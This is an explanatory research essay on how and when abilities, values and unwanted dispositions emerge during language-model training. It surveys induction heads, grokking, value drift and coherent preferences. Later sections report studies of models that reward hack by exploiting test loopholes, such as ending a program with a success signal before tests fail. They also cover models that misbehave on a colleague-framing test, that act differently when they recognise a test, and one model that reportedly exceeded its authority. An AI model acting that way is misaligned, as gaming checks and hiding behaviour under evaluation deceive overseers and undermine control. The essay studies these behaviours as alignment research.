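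Mukherjee and colleagues also found that longer training mostly moved models along the same line as shorter training, so the trait spread to other fields as the model learned it in the trained one. If the model had first learned narrow habits and later replaced them with a general trait, as in grokking, longer training should have raised the rate in other fields without much change in the trained one, putting longer runs above the line for shorter ones. A late switch could still occur in much longer training, or at a point between the finished runs they compared.

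## What records of large training runs show

To observe a general trait replacing narrow habits late in training, researchers need closely spaced checkpoints from a single long run, preferably one in which nobody built the trait in on purpose. They have such records for a few abilities and, more recently, for a few values. One ability appears abruptly, early in training. In the runs researchers followed, models' expressed values also changed quickly, but at the start of fine-tuning rather than after a long period in which the model looked finished.

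### Induction heads

The best-documented abrupt change in language models is the formation of induction heads, circuits that continue a pattern from earlier in a text. If a story has mentioned "Mrs Dursley" and the word "Mrs" comes up again, an induction head finds the earlier "Mrs" and makes the model more likely to predict "Dursley" next. The circuit needs two attention heads (units that move information between positions in the text) in different layers. One records, at each token (a word or piece of a word), which token came before it. The other uses those records to find where to copy from.

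Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 transformers through training. To measure how much earlier text improves a model's predictions, they subtracted its loss on the 500th token of a passage from its loss on the 50th. The difference was under 0.15 nats until the model had trained on about 2.5 billion tokens, reached about 0.4 nats by 5 billion, and then stayed there. The difference was similar in models of very different sizes. Induction heads formed while it was rising, and the training loss briefly fell faster.

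Two interventions suggest that the induction heads caused the improvement. One-layer models, which normally can't form the circuit, improved little until the researchers changed the architecture so that one layer was enough. In small attention-only models, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all of the improvement. The researchers ran no removal tests on the largest models and had only 15 checkpoints for them, so the evidence there is mainly that the heads formed at the same time as the models improved.

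The window ran from perhaps 1% to 2% of the way through a large model's training, or about a hundredth of the run, whereas the cleanup phase in Nanda and colleagues' addition network took up 12%. But the amount of text the model had read also doubled in that window. If training had stopped at 10 billion tokens, the same change would have filled a quarter of the run. Measured as a share of the run, an early change looks more sudden the longer training continues.

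There was no delay, because the models were still improving on their training text when the circuit formed. The circuit also made some predictions worse, because the models used the general rule in some places where it didn't apply. For example, after two mentions of "Mrs Dursley", a model gave the first "Mrs Potter" a lower probability than it had before it formed induction heads.

Experiments on small synthetic tasks have since shown more about how induction heads form. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), the loss dropped suddenly to near zero as the circuit formed. Earlier in training, the first layer's heads had helped reduce the loss directly, but by the end, cutting them off from the output lowered accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points. The network had apparently started with a cruder method and then stopped relying on it. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads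 for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) simplified the task and the network until they could prove that 19 numbers describe the weights throughout training. Three of the 19 account for the circuit's appearance. The time before it appears grows with the square of the text's length, so doubling the length makes the wait about four times as long.

Induction heads fit the explanation that abrupt learning comes from interdependent parts, because the two heads involved do a great deal together but little separately. They are also an unusually favorable case, because copying follows an exact rule and helps on almost any document. Work on trait directions has not found a comparable pair of parts behind flattery or caution.

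### Generalization in OLMoE, one field at a time

Induction heads involve no delay, so they don't show whether a large model ever fits part of its data and generalizes from it only much later. Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) report in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* that this happens in OLMoE, an open model with 7 billion weights. Each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and the model sends each token to only a few of them.

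The researchers tracked 10,000 training passages in each of four fields (mathematics, code, common sense and organic chemistry) across ten evenly spaced checkpoints. A passage counted as memorized from the checkpoint at which its loss fell below a threshold and stayed close to its final value. They set the thresholds so that 20 to 25% of the passages qualified before the end of training. To measure generalization, they lightly fine-tuned each checkpoint to follow instructions and then ran standard benchmarks.

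Passages reached a low loss at different times, and the model as a whole made no single jump. Benchmark scores began to improve steadily only after the model had memorized enough passages. Mathematics and code required many more memorized passages than common sense did. Li and colleagues then split the passages and the test questions into groups and paired the groups that were similar in meaning. In the four pairs they plot, all from mathematics, accuracy jumped some time after the loss had leveled off, and the delay was longer for passages that the model memorized later. They call this local grokking.

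The leaps are partly a product of how Li and colleagues sorted the questions. Suppose a model's accuracy on a benchmark rises evenly from 0% to 100% over ten checkpoints, and the model keeps answering a question correctly once it has got it right. If you group the questions by the checkpoint at which the model first gets them right, every group jumps from 0% to 100% in one step, even though overall accuracy rose steadily. Li and colleagues used nearly this method, assigning a question to a checkpoint if the model answered it correctly from then on, with at most one later error. They also concentrated on passages that the model memorized early, which leaves more checkpoints after memorization at which the model could start getting the matching questions right.

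The delay also differs from the one in modular addition. OLMoE was trained on most of its passages only about once, so a low loss on a passage may reflect what the model learned from other text, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. A model that can predict mathematical web pages before it can solve mathematics problems has learned two different tasks at different times, whereas the addition network's training and test examples belonged to the same task. The checkpoints are also about 120,000 steps apart, which is too far to measure abruptness, because a change as quick as the formation of induction heads could begin and end between two of them.

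The evidence from inside the model doesn't depend on how the questions were sorted. For each passage, Li and colleagues listed the experts the model used most heavily in each layer, then counted the edits needed to turn one passage's list into another's. After the loss on a group of passages leveled off, the model kept routing passages from the same field through increasingly similar experts, especially in the early layers. Passages from different fields showed no such trend. As in the addition network, the model was reorganizing itself while the loss stayed flat. But this reorganization was gradual and happened separately in each field, which fits the idea of many small transitions that average out.

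### How soon expressed values change

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, tracked opinions through fine-tuning in the same way. They started from four open models trained only to predict text, two from the Llama-3 family and two from Qwen-3, with 3 to 8 billion weights. They fine-tuned these on sample conversations, saving a checkpoint every 500 steps with one dataset and every 100 with another. Each checkpoint answered 550 questions five times each, on 11 topics such as whether to stop immigration. GPT-4o then estimated how likely each answer was to support, oppose or stay neutral on the topic.

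Training the smallest Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, raised its average probability of a neutral stance on immigration by 38 percentage points. That probability came within the margin of error of its peak after 9% of the training steps. Training the same model on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions, raised the probability of a neutral stance by 1 point and of a supportive one by 15. In each case, the model moved towards the most common stance in its training data. About 72% of the relevant examples in WildChat were neutral, and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive. Developers use both datasets mainly to teach a model to follow instructions, so these shifts in stance were unplanned.

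This change is abrupt by the definition used here, but it comes early in training, whereas grokking comes late. The curve is steep at the start and then flattens, like the curve for a single weight trained alone in the earlier calculations. Fine-tuning may only have had to change how often the model expressed stances it could already express. The 9% figure also depends on the margin of error, because a noisier curve comes within that margin of its peak sooner.

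Bhatia and colleagues then gave the models preference training on compared pairs of replies, using three methods. PPO trains a reward model first, while DPO and SimPO learn from the pairs directly. The researchers conclude that this stage changes values very little when it uses popular datasets, but not all of their figures for one of these datasets, UltraFeedback, fit that conclusion. The table gives the change in the average probability of a supportive stance.

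| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +5 points | +7 points | +11 points |
| Immigration | +11 points | +2 points | +18 points |
| Climate change | +20 points | +1 point | +27 points |

A 27-point shift is hard to call minimal when a 15-point shift counts as an effect of the earlier stage. Nearly all the reported peaks of these changes fall at multiples of 7% of the run, which suggests about 14 checkpoints. Most of the peaks came between the second and sixth checkpoints, so a jump is hard to distinguish from a steady rise.

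In the popular preference datasets, the preferred and rejected replies usually express similar opinions, so training on them puts little pressure on the model's values. Bhatia and colleagues therefore wrote contrasting pairs of replies for 9,453 prompts. When the preferred replies supported immigration, DPO raised the smallest Llama model's support by 53 points and SimPO raised it by 15. PPO left it unchanged, probably because PPO penalizes moving away from the starting model, and a weaker penalty allowed larger shifts. Preference training could therefore still change the values that fine-tuning had set. If a model's values stay constant through preference training, a developer could easily conclude that they have consolidated when the training has only put little pressure on them.

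*SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026), an informal update from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, took versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only learned to predict text and fine-tuned them on sample replies. It then compared them with the production models, which also go through later stages such as reinforcement learning. Both kinds of model made the wrong choice in ethical dilemmas, refused harmless requests, cheated on a programming task and recognized that they were being tested at similar rates. This dates those traits to pretraining or the first round of fine-tuning, at least in Gemini, but a single checkpoint at the end of a stage can't show how the traits developed during that stage.

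In a follow-up post, Google DeepMind reports that removing fine-tuning examples that show unwanted traits is often surprisingly ineffective at preventing those traits. If a trait came from a few conspicuous examples, filtering them out should have prevented it. The trait may instead come from pretraining, or from weak influences spread over many of the remaining examples.

### Larger models are not later checkpoints

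An opinion about immigration is a long way from a goal. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, came closer to testing for a unified one by asking whether a model's preferences fit together. They had 23 finished language models choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They then looked for a set of scores that would explain each model's choices:

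P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

Here μ is an outcome's average score, σ² is how much that score varies, and Φ converts a position on a bell curve into a probability. If x averages 1 and y averages 0, and both have a variance of 1, the model should choose x about 76% of the time.

Scores predicted choices better in larger models. Larger models were also less likely to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The largest did so in under 1% of the sampled triples, compared with 25% for random choices. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their top-scoring option more than 60% of the time. Larger models also gave lower scores to futures in which their own strongest preferences had reversed. Together, these results are some evidence that large models' preferences are more unified than a loose set of habits would be.

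The steady rise doesn't show how values form during training, because each point on the graph is a finished model, plotted by its size or its score on the general knowledge exam MMLU. Suppose a small, a medium and a large model finish training with cycles in 10%, 5% and 1% of triples. The large model could have gone from 25% to 1% within a few hours or declined evenly over months, and the graph would look the same. A jump between two sizes also wouldn't show how either model changed during training.

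Successive generations of a product are also a poor substitute for training steps, because developers change the data, the methods and often the size of the model between them. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, by Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, reports that scores for traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction rose from OpenAI's o3 to GPT-5 and then GPT-5.5. This trend is across OpenAI's releases, with only one point for each model.

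In their comparison, scores on different alignment tests had an average rank correlation of only 0.107 across a range of OpenAI models. This was more than chance would produce, and a single pattern explained 28% of the variation, compared with 15 to 21% in shuffled data. But if each model had one dominant disposition to behave well or badly, its scores on tests of deception, flattery and cheating would presumably be much more strongly correlated.

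### When models learn to cheat

Orthonormal's argument about goals concerned reinforcement learning, where researchers have studied one unwanted disposition, *reward hacking*, in some detail. A model reward hacks when it earns reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) reported that models that learned to cheat in the company's own coding exercises went on to misbehave in unrelated tests.

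We should expect cheating itself to appear fairly suddenly. Suppose a model cheats on a share p of problems, cheating earns one point more than an honest attempt, and a single weight controls the tendency to cheat. Under the simplest form of reinforcement learning, the share grows at the rate

dp/dt = p²(1 − p)²

If cheating starts at 1%, it takes about 95 units of time to reach 10% and only about 27 more to reach 90%. Training can strengthen cheating only when the model tries it, so it spreads faster once it is common. This process does not involve memorization.

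It is less clear whether a wider change of character accompanies the cheating. Golechha, Black and Bloom repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with four open models of 7 to 120 billion weights (*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, 2026). They gave the models programming problems with three loopholes, one of which let the model end the program with a success signal before any test could fail. In some runs, the instructions described the loopholes and told the model not to use them. In others, the model had first trained on about 70,000 invented documents that described the loopholes. The experimenters added the loopholes on purpose, but they never rewarded the wider misbehavior they tested for.

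The models ended up cheating in most runs that included instructions about the loopholes, and in all four runs where the two Olmo models had learned about the loopholes from documents. Misbehavior beyond cheating was inconsistent. In one of the most misaligned runs, the average misbehavior rate across six tests was 12.8%, but most of that came from one test about framing a colleague, in which the model misbehaved 65% of the time, while the other five averaged 2.4%. A unified malicious goal should have shown up in more than one test. Two of the four models had also become more misaligned after training on the documents alone, before they could be rewarded for cheating.

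Golechha and colleagues report misalignment at every checkpoint for only one run. For the others, they chose a single checkpoint by hand, just after cheating peaked. That is a reasonable way to test whether wider misbehavior occurs, but it can't show whether the misbehavior rose before, with or after the cheating. The cheating was not always permanent. One model with 32 billion weights learned to cheat and then stopped. In several long runs, the reward collapsed almost to zero, and the model then learned to cheat again, more robustly. Golechha and colleagues can't explain this but suspect it may be a quirk of the training method.

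### What developers' reports add

Companies that train the largest models can save as many checkpoints as they like, but their published results on dispositions often compare only two. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025), by Apollo Research and OpenAI, reports that evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is in a test, rose from 2% to 20.6% in one experimental run. These two numbers are consistent with a steady climb, a jump on the last day, or a rise to 40% followed by a decline.

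Evaluation awareness could also distort measurements of other dispositions. Golechha and colleagues found that telling one of their cheating models it was in a test reduced its misbehavior more than asking it to behave well did. They tested only two models on small samples and are not confident in the result. But if it holds, and awareness grows during training, measured misbehavior could fall while the underlying disposition stayed the same.

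Tests of finished models are even less informative about when a tendency formed. Reuters reported in September 2026 (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*) that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within the scope of its authority. The tendency to exceed that scope could have been present since pretraining, grown over months of reinforcement learning, or appeared shortly before the tests.

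Developers could run the same tests on earlier checkpoints, and outsiders could do so with Olmo 3, whose makers publish checkpoints from every stage. Early checkpoints are difficult to test because a model that has only learned to predict text follows instructions poorly, so Li and colleagues fine-tuned each checkpoint before testing it. This does little harm to a test of mathematics, but it is a serious problem for a test of values, because fine-tuning can change the stances a model expresses within a tenth of a run. Giving every checkpoint identical fine-tuning would help, since any differences between them would then come from pretraining. But if the fine-tuning gave all of them the same trait, the model would appear to have always had it.
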